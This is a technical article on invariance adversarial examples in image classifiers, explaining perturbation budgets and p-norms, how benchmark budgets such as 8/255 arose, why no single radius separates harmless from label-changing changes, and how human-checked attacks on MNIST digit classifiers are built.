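# Invariance adversarial examples and the upper limit of meaningful perturbation budgets

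## Perturbation budgets and the assumption behind them

An invariance adversarial example is an input altered so that its correct label changes but a machine learning model's prediction stays the same. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 of its 784 pixels. The image came from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale digit images. A model built to resist small changes still classifies the altered image as a 3.

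An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one class from a fixed list, in this case the digits 0 to 9. Changes too small for a person to notice can make an ordinary classifier give a wrong answer, and researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. To prevent such errors, designers usually require the classifier to give the same answer for every image within some distance of the original. This distance is the perturbation budget, written ε. If ε is large enough to let a 3 become a 5, the requirement itself causes errors.

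### Measuring a change

A budget needs a measure of size. Write the change to an image as a list v of differences, one for each pixel (or one for each of a pixel's three colour values), with brightness running from 0 to 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the family of measures that most researchers use, the p-norms:

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

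Suppose an image has four pixels, and an attacker brightens the first by 0.3, darkens the third by 0.4 and leaves the other two alone. Then v = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0), and its size depends on the norm:

- L0 counts the pixels that differ: 2.
- L1 adds up the sizes of the differences: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- L∞ is the largest single difference: 0.4.

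An input's norm ball is the set of all inputs within distance ε of it. An L0 budget of 20 lets an attacker repaint 20 pixels completely, which is how the 3 became a 5. An L∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε. The sizes of budgets in different norms are therefore not comparable. For example, CIFAR-10 is a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, such as ship and frog, and each image has 3,072 values. Shifting every value by 8/255 of the brightness range, about 3%, is a change of 0.031 in L∞ and 1.74 in L2.

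None of these norms came from the study of vision. Carlini and Wagner relied on earlier suggestions that the norms roughly approximate human perceptual similarity, but added that no distance metric measures it perfectly.

### Training and scoring a robust classifier

Why should a change of 3% matter to a classifier at all? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, answered with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results. An attacker adds ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every pixel with a negative one. The sum rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n the number of pixels. The L∞ size of the change is still ε, but its effect grows with n, so thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large one. Neural networks behave linearly enough for a similar trick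 to work on them. The fast gradient sign method computes how the model's loss J (a number that measures how wrong its answer is) responds to each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the model's parameters and y is the correct label of x. Projected gradient descent, a stronger attack, takes many smaller steps of this kind and projects the image back into the norm ball whenever a step moves it outside.

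Adversarial training puts such images into the training set. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its aim as a contest between an attacker and a trainer:

minimise over θ: E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker picks the change δ that does the most damage, and the trainer picks the parameters that keep the average damage low. E is the average over the data. The label y is that of the unaltered image, and no one checks whether it still fits x + δ. Goodfellow and colleagues had already described this arrangement as replacing a human labeler with a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points".

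The standard score has the same structure. For a classifier f, Tramèr and colleagues define the robust error at budget ε as

robust error = E [ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x + Δ) ≠ y} ]

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. A single change anywhere in the ball that moves the answer away from y makes the whole test image count as a failure. Robust accuracy is one minus this error: the share of test inputs for which the model gives the original label everywhere in the norm ball. The digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues was right on 98.8% of unaltered MNIST images and on 89.3% under their strongest attack at an L∞ budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, at 8/255, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%.

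Those figures for accuracy under attack are estimates. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust models, that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no efficient method is known. An attack gives an upper bound, because it may miss a damaging change. To tighten the bound, the leaderboard uses AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images where the earlier ones failed. Certified robustness gives a lower bound, often a very loose one, by proving that the model's answer is constant throughout a norm ball. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, prefer proofs to attacks where proofs are possible, but point out that a certificate generally covers only the particular inputs someone has checked. A certificate also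 doesn't establish whether the answer should be constant throughout the ball.

### The assumption

Training, attack scores and certificates all rest on the assumption that every change within the budget preserves the true label, meaning that x + Δ belongs to the same class as x for every test input x and every Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε. Carlini and colleagues say this assumption motivates the usual definition of an adversarial example. Croce and colleagues write that researchers choose thresholds so that the true label "should" stay the same. Because the assumption is about how people label images, attacking a model cannot test it.

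Researchers still have decent reasons to use norm balls. Norm balls make robustness a definite quantity that different groups can measure and compare, and researchers don't have to ask people about every candidate image. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers do not confine themselves to norm balls, but argue that a model that fails inside one will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. That argument supports using small balls, but it doesn't help determine how large a ball may become.

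### Where the usual budgets came from

The earliest justification for perturbation budgets rests on the limited precision of digital images, which often store each brightness value in 8 bits and so discard any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier should not respond to differences that the camera or file format would discard. This argument is hard to dispute, but it applies only to changes smaller than one brightness level.

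"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gives a second reason for its MNIST budget, one that allows much larger perturbations. It argues that a classifier should handle changes within a range of width 0.5 because the digits are nearly binary, with each pixel roughly recording "ink" or "no ink". The paper uses ε = 0.25 and reports that people can read the perturbed images without difficulty. For CIFAR-10, it uses ε = 0.1 on rescaled pixel values but gives no comparable argument.

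A weak point of the ink argument is that people can see a grey stroke on a black background, even though rounding every pixel to black or white would undo any change smaller than 0.5 to a purely binary image. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) considered a classifier that rounds its input at 0.5 before classifying it. Most L∞ changes have no effect on such a classifier, so it looks very robust. Yet rounding can make two images identical even when a person would read one as a 1 and the other as a 4.

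Mądry and colleagues trained and tested with the two most familiar budgets, 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, in 2017. They wanted the set of allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity and described the L∞ ball as a natural notion that others had recently studied, but they gave no argument for the exact values. They did note that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, and that MNIST digits altered by 4.5 in L2 could confuse a person. Other researchers then adopted the budgets along with the group's publicly available models. According to Croce and colleagues, testing new L∞ attacks on those models became common practice.

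On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the budget came down over time. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) report that earlier work trained against targeted attacks, which must push an image into one particular wrong class. One such baseline, tested at 16/255, was only 3.1% accurate. Untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong class, are harder to resist, and Shafahi and colleagues write that "for this reason smaller ε values are typically used". They trained at budgets from 2/255 to 7/255 and found robust training difficult at large ε. Their method reached about 43% accuracy at 2/255 and, with the same network design, about 32% at 4/255. *Fast is better than free* (2020) also reported ImageNet models trained at 2/255 and 4/255. The budget thus seems to have settled at 4/255 because training still worked there,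 without any test of what people see at that size.

Croce and colleagues then fixed the budgets for their RobustBench leaderboard: 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet. They said the literature had established these thresholds. These budgets have remained in use. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness, and *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) refers to 8/255 as the common setting for natural images, though it mainly uses 4/255 itself.

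Perturbation budgets outside image benchmarks may be no better founded. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) says that researchers have picked them arbitrarily for each dataset. It proposes setting a target success rate for the attack, measured as the proportion of the model's accuracy that the attack removes, and choosing the ε that produces it. This makes the choice systematic, but the chosen ε depends only on the model's loss of accuracy, which a perturbation that changes the true label can cause just as one that preserves it can.

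Carlini and colleagues asked researchers in 2019 to justify any bound they impose, and gave some rough reference points. At an L∞ size of 0.3, people can often still read an MNIST digit. At 0.2, or 51/255, noise makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. These figures show where noise ruins a picture, but a change designed to suggest another class may need less. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, place the limit for CIFAR-10 lower. From example images, they judge attacks at 8/255 imperceptible and therefore safe for the label, attacks at 16/255 mixed, and attacks at 32/255 large enough to change the label in many cases. Even 8/255 may not be safe, because Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated from a small human study that about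 10% of attacked images at that size no longer fit their original label.

### The oracle and the two definitions

To claim that a label has changed, one needs a way to determine the true label. Tramèr and colleagues define an oracle, O, as a function that maps any possible input to either one of the classes or the symbol ⊥, which means that the input has no label. For handwritten digits, the classes are the ten digits, and in practice the agreement of human labellers stands in for the oracle. The ⊥ symbol is needed because a large budget also allows perturbations that ruin an image without turning it into anything else. For example, a uniformly grey square is not a digit, so a classifier that labels it 3 has not mistaken one digit for another.

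Broadly, an adversarial example is any input x′ constructed so that the model's label differs from the oracle's, f(x′) ≠ O(x′). Searching for such inputs directly would require consulting the oracle about every candidate, so researchers settled for making small changes to inputs whose labels they already knew. Tramèr and colleagues give two definitions of adversarial examples made by such bounded changes. Both start from an input x that the model classifies correctly, so that f(x) = O(x) = y.

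| | Sensitivity adversarial example | Invariance adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | changes: f(x′) ≠ f(x) | stays the same: f(x′) = f(x) |
| True label | assumed to stay the same: O(x′) = O(x) | becomes another class: O(x′) ≠ O(x) and O(x′) ≠ ⊥ |
| Size of the change | ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε | ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε |

The definition of a sensitivity example assumes that the true label stays the same, so a computer can search for such examples without human help. An invariance example requires someone to establish that the true label has changed, which makes the search slower and harder to automate. A sensitivity example exploits a model's response to a change that is irrelevant to the task, while an invariance example exploits excessive invariance, the model's failure to respond to a change that matters. Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate excessive invariance with a classifier that gives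 every input the same answer. It has no sensitivity examples because no change can alter its answer, but any input of another class exposes its invariance. Robust accuracy would still expose this model, because it is wrong on the unaltered test images of every class but one. Robust accuracy is less useful for a classifier that labels the test images correctly but fails to respond to meaningful changes to them.

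The definition that Jacobsen and colleagues used in 2019 set no limit on the size of the change, which makes it too broad when applied to a model's final answer. Suppose a classifier misclassifies an unaltered 8 as a 3. Let x be any 3 that it classifies correctly, and let x′ be the misclassified 8. The model gives the same answer for both but their true labels differ, so the 8 would count as an invariance adversarial example, even though it is an ordinary test error and involves no attack. The bound ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε rules this out unless the two images happen to be that close together. It also places the error inside the norm ball, where robust training requires a constant answer.

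Benchmarks of the previous decade assumed that no perturbation within the budget ε changes an input's true class. When that holds, invariance examples exist only at sizes larger than ε, so the budget can contain only the other kind of failure, in which the model's prediction changes but the true class does not. Both kinds can occur within the budget once ε exceeds the label-changing distance of some input, which is the size of the smallest change that turns it into another class. A developer who moves from 8/255 to 32/255 and keeps a respectable robust accuracy seems to have shown more robustness. But wherever the larger ball contains images of another class, robust accuracy counts a correct prediction on those images as a failure and the original label as a success, and adversarial training at that budget rewards the model for predicting the original label.

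## Theory: why no single radius fits every change

For an input x with true label y, Tramèr and colleagues write the label-changing distance as

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} }

Changes that only make the image unreadable do not count toward the label-changing distance. This distance depends on the input, the norm and the oracle but not on the model, so it is the same for a robust classifier and an ordinary one. For the 3 that became a 5 after 20 pixels changed, the distance is at most 20 in L0.

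A budget smaller than ε*(x) for every test input would keep other classes out of every norm ball. But two changes of the same size can affect the meaning of an image very differently, so a budget this small also excludes many changes that a classifier should ignore.

### When distance and meaning disagree

Jacobsen and colleagues altered a photograph of a tennis ball in two ways. A nearly invisible change had an L2 size of 24.3, while a change that removed the ball and left a strawberry had a size of 23.2. They concede that the label is debatable because the photograph contains two objects. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in L∞. Noise, motion blur and extra colour saturation were each applied to a photograph of a rose hip with a size of 240/255, almost the full brightness range. The fruit remained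 recognisable each time, but another change of the same size gave the image a different class.

Tramèr and colleagues define what it would take for a distance to avoid such cases. A distance is aligned with the oracle if, for every input x, all inputs with the same label as x are closer to x than all inputs with a different label. Write s for any input with the same label and t for any input with a different one:

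O(s) = O(x) and O(t) ≠ O(x) imply dist(x, s) < dist(x, t)

A single exception makes the distance misaligned.

No norm can meet this condition for handwritten digits. If someone blends a 3 into a 5 in very small steps, two consecutive, almost identical images must have different labels. The last image that people still read as a 3 is then closer to an image with another label than to most other 3s. The same argument applies to any task in which one class can gradually change into another, so norms are usually misaligned.

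### The trade-off

Let t be the nearest input to x in another class, so the distance from x to t is ε*(x). Let s be an input with the same label as x that is farther from x than t is. A designer must choose a radius ε for the ball around x.

If ε is smaller than ε*(x), the ball contains no input of another class, so a constant answer causes no invariance error. But s lies outside the ball, so a model can pass the robustness test at x and still misclassify s, even though the change from x to s was harmless.

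If ε is at least ε*(x), the ball contains t. A model that passes the test gives t the same label as x, but the oracle gives t a different label, so t is an invariance adversarial example.

A model tested with the smaller radius may get s wrong, but a good model may avoid that error. With the larger radius, every model that passes the test at x is wrong about t, whatever its architecture or training, because passing requires the wrong answer on t.

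The argument needs t to belong to a real class. The definition of alignment treats an unreadable image as having a different label, but ε*(x) ignores unreadable images. If a norm were misaligned only because of unreadable images, there might be no harmless change larger than ε*(x). The strawberry example shows that the conflict also arises with real classes.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the counterpart of ε*(x) for text, the "Human Bound", which is the largest radius within which every altered text keeps the oracle's judgement. A model's certified radius can exceed that bound if the model and the oracle disagree somewhere inside the certified radius.

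### A worked example with two features

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers (a, b), and the oracle labels it by the sign of a alone. Tramèr and colleagues use this oracle in a larger model of how datasets can reward the wrong features. The point (0.5, 0) is positive, and it stays positive however much b changes. Its label-changing distance in L∞ is 0.5, because the label becomes negative once a falls by more than that.

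At a radius of 0.4, a ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 and b from −0.4 to 0.4. Every point in the ball is positive, so passing the test requires answering "positive" throughout. A faulty model that answers "negative" whenever a is below 0 or b is above 0.5 passes, because it is right everywhere in the ball. But it gets (0.5, 0.6) wrong, even though only the irrelevant number has changed.

At a radius of 0.6, the faulty model fails the test, as it should. However, *a* now ranges from −0.1 to 1.1, and the true label is negative in one-twelfth of the ball. To pass, a model must wrongly label (−0.1, 0) as positive, so a classifier that matches the oracle on every input fails.

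| Changed input | Size of change | True label | Model that passes at 0.4 | Model that passes at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.6) | 0.6 | positive | may be right or wrong | must be right |
| (−0.1, 0) | 0.6 | negative | may be right or wrong | must be wrong |
| (0.5, 3) | 3 | positive | may be right or wrong | may be right or wrong |

The radius of 0.6 also does not cover the harmless change to (0.5, 3). Covering it takes a radius of 3, and about 42% of that ball is negative. Since b can change without limit, no finite radius covers every harmless change, and every radius above 0.5 includes harmful ones.

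Muthukumar and colleagues describe the same problem by measuring, for each direction, how far one can move from x before the true label changes. From (0.5, 0), this distance is 0.5 as a decreases and unlimited as b changes. The L2 label-changing distance is the smallest of these distances, and a ball applies it in every direction. Muthukumar and colleagues propose a measure of change that takes direction into account.

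### Different inputs need different radii

The point (5, 0) is also positive, but its label-changing distance is 5. A radius of 0.4 is close to the limit for (0.5, 0) but less than a tenth of the limit for (5, 0). *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) argues more generally that samples shouldn't be expected to share the same radius of robustness, because some inputs lie arbitrarily close to a class boundary. Jacobsen and colleagues found in practice that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than others, and they warned that a consistent radius for a whole dataset may be difficult to set.

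In *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) replaced the fixed ball with a region that adapts to each input. For a two-class problem, the region around x contains every point closer to x than to any input of the opposite class. They proved that one classifier is constant on each of these regions and is as accurate as the best possible classifier. It gives any point outside the data the label of the nearest input in the data. They also proved that no equally accurate classifier can be robust on regions that are strictly larger around every input.

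Adaptive regions remove the conflict between inputs but not between directions, because they still rely on an ordinary distance. In the two-feature task, suppose negative inputs fill the area where a < 0. Directly above (0.5, 0), the adaptive region ends at b = 0.5, because higher points are closer to the negative area than to (0.5, 0). The region therefore still excludes the harmless change to (0.5, 0.6).

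Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also note that no classifier can be robust at two differently labelled inputs whose regions overlap. Fixed balls can overlap in this way when unreadable images separate two classes. If a 3 and a 5 are a distance D apart, with only unreadable images near either digit until the other is reached, each has a label-changing distance of about D, but their balls meet at a radius of D/2. To be robust at both digits, a classifier would have to label the unreadable image halfway between them as both a 3 and a 5, so any classifier fails at one or both digits, although neither ball contains an image of another class. A budget below every label-changing distance can therefore still be too large for any classifier to satisfy.

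### Constant answers, spheres and linear maps

Jacobsen and colleagues had used simpler constructions in 2019 to separate the two kinds of error. Their extreme case was a constant classifier, and they concluded from it that discussions of accuracy versus robustness should also cover invariance.

A less extreme construction starts from a dataset that Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) introduced in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Each input is a random point on one of two spheres with the same centre, and the classifier has to identify which sphere it is on. The inner sphere has radius 1, and the outer sphere has an arbitrarily chosen radius of 1.3. In 500 dimensions, their neural network made no mistakes on 20 million random points. An attack that stayed on the inner sphere still found misclassified points, at an average distance of 0.18 from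 the starting points.

Jacobsen and colleagues replaced the network with a classifier with a known defect. It measures a point's distance from the centre using only 490 of the 500 coordinates, and labels the point "outer" if that distance exceeds about 1.14. The other ten coordinates usually contribute very little, so the classifier scores nearly 100% on ordinary test data. For a typical inner point, the 490 coordinates have a combined length of about 0.99 and the other ten about 0.14. For a typical outer point, the lengths are about 1.29 and 0.18.

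To make an invariance example, an attacker takes an inner point, leaves the visible coordinates alone and stretches the hidden ones from 0.14 to about 0.84. The point now lies on the outer sphere, but the classifier still measures 0.99 and labels it "inner". The change has an L2 size of about 0.70. To make a sensitivity example, the attacker takes an outer point, shrinks its visible part to just below 1.14 and stretches the hidden part to about 0.63. The point stays on the outer sphere, but the classifier now labels it "inner". This change has an L2 size of about 0.47.

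Each attack works from only one sphere. A sensitivity attack fails on inner points because their total length is 1, so the visible part cannot reach 1.14 while the point stays on the inner sphere. An invariance attack fails on outer points that the classifier gets right because their visible part is longer than 1.14, so changing only the hidden coordinates cannot reduce the total length to 1. A tester who tried only sensitivity attacks on inner points would find nothing wrong.

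The spheres example shows that the two attacks can expose different errors, but not that fixing one kind causes the other. Both kinds come from the ten coordinates the classifier doesn't use, and a classifier that used all 500 could avoid both. The conflict in the two-feature example comes from the radius instead, and it persists even for a perfect classifier.

Jacobsen and colleagues also considered a linear map, which multiplies a change v by a matrix A. The largest singular value of A is the greatest factor by which the map can stretch a change, and the smallest singular value is the least. Some small changes have big effects when the largest value is high, and some big changes have little effect when the smallest is low. The map may even erase some changes entirely. The two values can vary independently, so Jacobsen and colleagues expected no simple relationship between sensitivity and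 invariance in practice.

In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) related the largest and smallest singular values through their ratio, the condition number. If a map stretches one direction by 10 and another by 0.1, the ratio is 100. Dividing the whole matrix by 10 reduces the excessive response to 1, but also reduces the weak response to 0.01. They call this an "inescapable compromise" for a map with a large ratio. It is inescapable only while the ratio stays fixed, and training could in principle lower the 10 without changing the 0.1. Singular values also don't show whether an invariance is a mistake. In the two-feature task, for example, a perfect classifier ignores b completely.

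### A perfect distance is as hard as a perfect classifier

Tramèr and colleagues prove in their Lemma 4 that building a distance aligned with the oracle, to replace a misaligned norm, is as hard as building a classifier that agrees with the oracle on every input.

With an aligned distance for handwritten digits, a nearest-neighbour classifier could label every digit correctly using only ten training images, one of each digit, whereas MNIST supplies 60,000. It would give each new image the label of the closest example. If the new image is a 7, alignment guarantees that the example 7 is closer than the other nine, because only that example has the same label. Adding one unreadable image to the collection would let the classifier recognise unreadable inputs too.

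For the other direction, anyone with a perfect classifier f can define an aligned distance. The distance between two inputs is 0 if f gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't, so inputs with the same label are always closer than inputs with different labels. This distance has no practical use, because a ball of radius 0.5 around a 7 contains every possible 7, and being robust in that ball just means classifying every 7 correctly.

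The lemma rules out first finding a perfect distance and then using it to train a perfect classifier, since anyone who had the distance would already have the classifier. Tramèr and colleagues infer that in general "we cannot hope to have such a distance function". That is a fair conclusion about exact alignment, but a robustness test can be useful without it.

The two-feature task shows why. Suppose the distance between two inputs is the difference in a alone. This distance is misaligned because (0.5, 0) is 4.5 away from (5, 0), which has the same label, but only 0.6 away from (−0.1, 0), which has a different label. Yet a ball of radius 0.4 around (0.5, 0) includes every possible value of b, so it covers both (0.5, 0.6) and (0.5, 3) without including any negative points. Defining this distance requires knowing that b is irrelevant, which is only part of solving the task.

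The lemma does not rule out such partial improvements, or a distance that is right for nearly all inputs. But an attacker will search for the inputs where an approximate distance is wrong. Muthukumar and colleagues point out that distances computed with neural networks to imitate human perception are themselves vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

### Budgets below the label-changing distance

Under the trade-off argument, an invariance error is guaranteed only when the budget reaches ε*(x). Tramèr and colleagues claim more broadly, from experiments on MNIST, that even models trained at L∞ budgets below 0.1 were more vulnerable to invariance attacks than undefended models. Their attacks used changes of 0.3 or 0.4 to alter the digits. A test at 0.1 does not constrain how a model classifies inputs that far away, so a model can pass it whether or not it misclassifies them.

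A model trained at a radius of 0.2 classified only 6% of images correctly under an ordinary attack at 0.3, so its robustness hardly extended past its training radius. But it was more vulnerable than an undefended model to invariance attacks of 0.3 and above, so its invariance did extend past that radius. The derivation doesn't explain this difference, which was observed in particular trained networks.

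*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, October 2026) suggests that small budgets need not reduce accuracy much. For a two-class problem, it compares the Bayes classifier, which assigns each input to its more probable class and is therefore the most accurate classifier possible, with the classifier that minimises robust error at budget ε. The paper proves that, within any bounded region, the two classifiers' boundaries are at most a constant times ε apart if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε apart if it has corners. The robust classifier therefore approaches the most accurate one as the budget shrinks to zero.

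The theorem is compatible with the MNIST results because its assumptions differ greatly from the experimental conditions. It applies to the best possible classifier, with unlimited data that can occur anywhere in the input space. MNIST digits occupy a tiny part of pixel space, and invariance examples may lie outside it. Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite data, but the required number of samples grows at least as fast as (1/ε) to the power 1.5d, where d is the number of dimensions. For 784 pixels and a budget of 0.3, that is more than 10⁶⁰⁰ images, ignoring constants. The theorem shows that small budgets don't inherently require excessive invariance, but it doesn't establish what a network learns from 60,000 digits.

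Later experiments have produced mixed results, and none settles the question for small budgets on digits. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* that adversarial training lowered a network's accuracy on 100 hand-made invariance examples from 80.0% to 57.9%. But they trained with a budget of 0.3, and Tramèr and colleagues had already changed the labels of some digits at that size.

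Balasubramanian and colleagues studied ImageNet models trained at the much smaller budget of 4/255. Their method moves a photograph of one class, such as a goose, step by step towards a photograph of another, such as a terrier. At each step it removes the part of the movement that would lower the model's confidence in "goose". The final image looks like a terrier, but the model still classifies it as a goose. They measured the model's average confidence in the original class across blends of the starting photograph and two such final images. Adversarial training raised this confidence from 0.56 to 0.83 for ResNet-50, a standard image network, which suggests greater invariance. It lowered the confidence from 0.68 to 0.59 for DeiT-S, a network with a different design. The final images for both robust models also resembled their targets less closely than those for the ordinary models. The changes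 to the photographs were far larger than 4/255, so these results don't measure errors inside the budget.

Measurements inside the network suggest the opposite. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) adjusted random noise until a network represented it almost exactly as it represented a chosen photograph. They asked people whether the result looked more like the photograph or the original noise. People chose the photograph about 5% of the time for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 99.5% of the time for one trained at an L2 budget of 3, so images that the second network treated as equivalent usually looked alike to people too. But when Nanda and colleagues searched for images that a network represented alike and people would find different, they succeeded against almost every model, including the robust ones.

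## Attacks on digit classifiers, checked by human labellers

Experiments on excessive invariance began with networks that can run backwards. An ordinary classifier discards information, so many different images can lead to the same output. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a classifier that discards nothing. It turns an image with d pixel values into d numbers, and the original image can be computed exactly from them. Only the first few numbers, one per class, determine the answer. These are the logits, which the classifier converts into class probabilities. Jacobsen and colleagues call the remaining numbers nuisance variables because they should hold only irrelevant details, such as handwriting style.

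Write F for the network, zₛ for the logits and zₙ for the nuisance variables. An attacker can take the logits of image A and the nuisance variables of image B, then run the network backwards:

x′ = F⁻¹(zₛ of A, zₙ of B)

The classifier gives x′ exactly the same class probabilities as A, but on both MNIST and ImageNet, x′ looked like B. If zₙ held only irrelevant details, x′ would have shown the digit from A in the style of B. Jacobsen and colleagues could combine almost any image with any set of class probabilities, and on ImageNet all 1,000 probabilities stayed the same.

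The ImageNet network was a reasonably good classifier. Its error rate was 29.5%, between those of two standard networks, ResNet-50 (24.7%) and ResNet-18 (30.4%). To check that the failure didn't come from the unusual design, Jacobsen and colleagues also attacked an ordinary ResNet-152, which failed in the same way. Because ResNet-152 cannot be run backwards, they adjusted the pixels of one photograph over 3,000 steps until the network's logits for it nearly matched those for another photograph.

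### A loss that uses all the evidence

Jacobsen and colleagues traced the problem to cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which rewards a classifier for giving the correct class a high probability. Their argument uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Because the network discards nothing, the information that an image x provides about its label y splits into two parts:

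I(y; x) = I(y; zₛ) + I(y; zₙ | zₛ)

The first part is what the logits reveal, and the second is what the nuisance variables add. Training with cross-entropy increases the first part. Once the logits identify the class, the loss doesn't push the network to use further evidence, even if that evidence would matter for unusual images. Jacobsen and colleagues tested this by training a second classifier to predict the digit from the nuisance variables alone. Its error rate on MNIST was 0.34%, slightly lower than the original classifier's 0.39%, so the nuisance variables identified the digit just as well as the logits did.

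Their proposed loss, independence cross-entropy, sets the network against this second classifier:

minimise over θ, maximise over φ: CE(logits) − CE(nuisance variables)

CE is the cross-entropy of each classifier, and θ and φ are the parameters of the network and the second classifier. The second classifier learns to predict the label from the nuisance variables, while the network learns to remove information about the label from them. A further term encourages the logits and the nuisance variables to be independent.

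After this training, swapping the nuisance variables changed the style of a digit but not its identity. The second classifier's error rate rose to 27.7%, while the main classifier's stayed at 0.38%. Guessing would give an error rate of about 90%, so the nuisance variables still contained a lot of information about the digit. Jacobsen and colleagues also proved that the logits keep all the information about the label under certain changes to the data. That theorem applies only when the nuisance variables contain no information about the label, which was not true of the trained network.

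In a separate test, each training image contained an easy clue, a single pixel on the left edge whose position indicated the digit's class. When this pixel was removed, the network trained with cross-entropy misclassified 57.1% of digits, and the one trained with the new loss misclassified 34.7%. When the clue was instead a background texture that no longer matched the digit at test time, the error rates were 73.7% and 60.0%. The new loss reduced the networks' reliance on the clue but didn't eliminate it.

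These attacks do not limit the size of the change. They show that a network can give two very different images the same output, but not that such pairs exist within the budgets researchers use for robustness.

### A classifier that rounds its pixels

The simplest case within a perturbation budget is a classifier that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, which loses little accuracy on MNIST's nearly binary digits. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.49 can raise black background pixels from 0 to 0.49 to draw a new stroke, and lower white ink pixels from 1 to 0.51 to fade an old one. A person sees two strokes of nearly equal brightness and may read a different digit. Rounding erases the new stroke and restores the old one, so the classifier gives its original answer.

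Jacobsen and colleagues, in their 2019 paper on norm-bounded robustness, used this classifier as a deliberately extreme example, but real defences on MNIST worked in much the same way. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, found that the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues did not perform much better than simple rounding. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) cites evidence that adversarial training on MNIST teaches networks to use thresholding filters, which suppress pixel values below a cut-off. Building such filters into a network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed to become robust. The same filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colour values are not concentrated near two extremes as MNIST's pixel values are. High L∞ robustness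 on MNIST may therefore be due largely to its nearly black-and-white images.

### How the attack works

Tramèr and colleagues looked for small changes to an image that make people see a different digit. Their attack does not use the model under test. Human labels are expensive, so they made one set of images, had people label it, and tested every model on it.

The L0 attack tries to change as few pixels as possible. Take an image of an 8:

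1. Collect all the training images that show other digits, leaving out the 20% that look least typical.
2. Make many variants of each one by rotating it up to 20 degrees, shifting it up to 6 pixels, slanting it up to 20% and resizing it up to 50%. These changes should not alter which digit a person sees.
3. Find the variant that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. In the example that Tramèr and colleagues illustrate, it is a 3.
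4. Mark every pixel where the 8 and the 3 differ by more than half the brightness range.
5. Group the marked pixels into connected regions with a clustering algorithm. In the example there are three regions, and only one of them matters for turning the 8 into a 3.
6. Apply every possible combination of regions to the 8. Three regions give eight candidates.
7. Score each candidate with a generative network, which has learned what images of each digit look like, and choose a candidate that makes a plausible 3 with few changes.

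Selecting regions this way halved the number of changed pixels on average. The successful images differed from their originals in an average of 25.9 of 784 pixels, about 3%. The search took minutes per image.

The L∞ attack also starts from transformed training images, but it chooses the target digit in advance. It always turns a 1 into a 7 or a 4, for example, because these targets gave more convincing results. It then moves every pixel towards the target image by at most ε:

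x′ᵢ = xᵢ + clip(tᵢ − xᵢ, −ε, ε)

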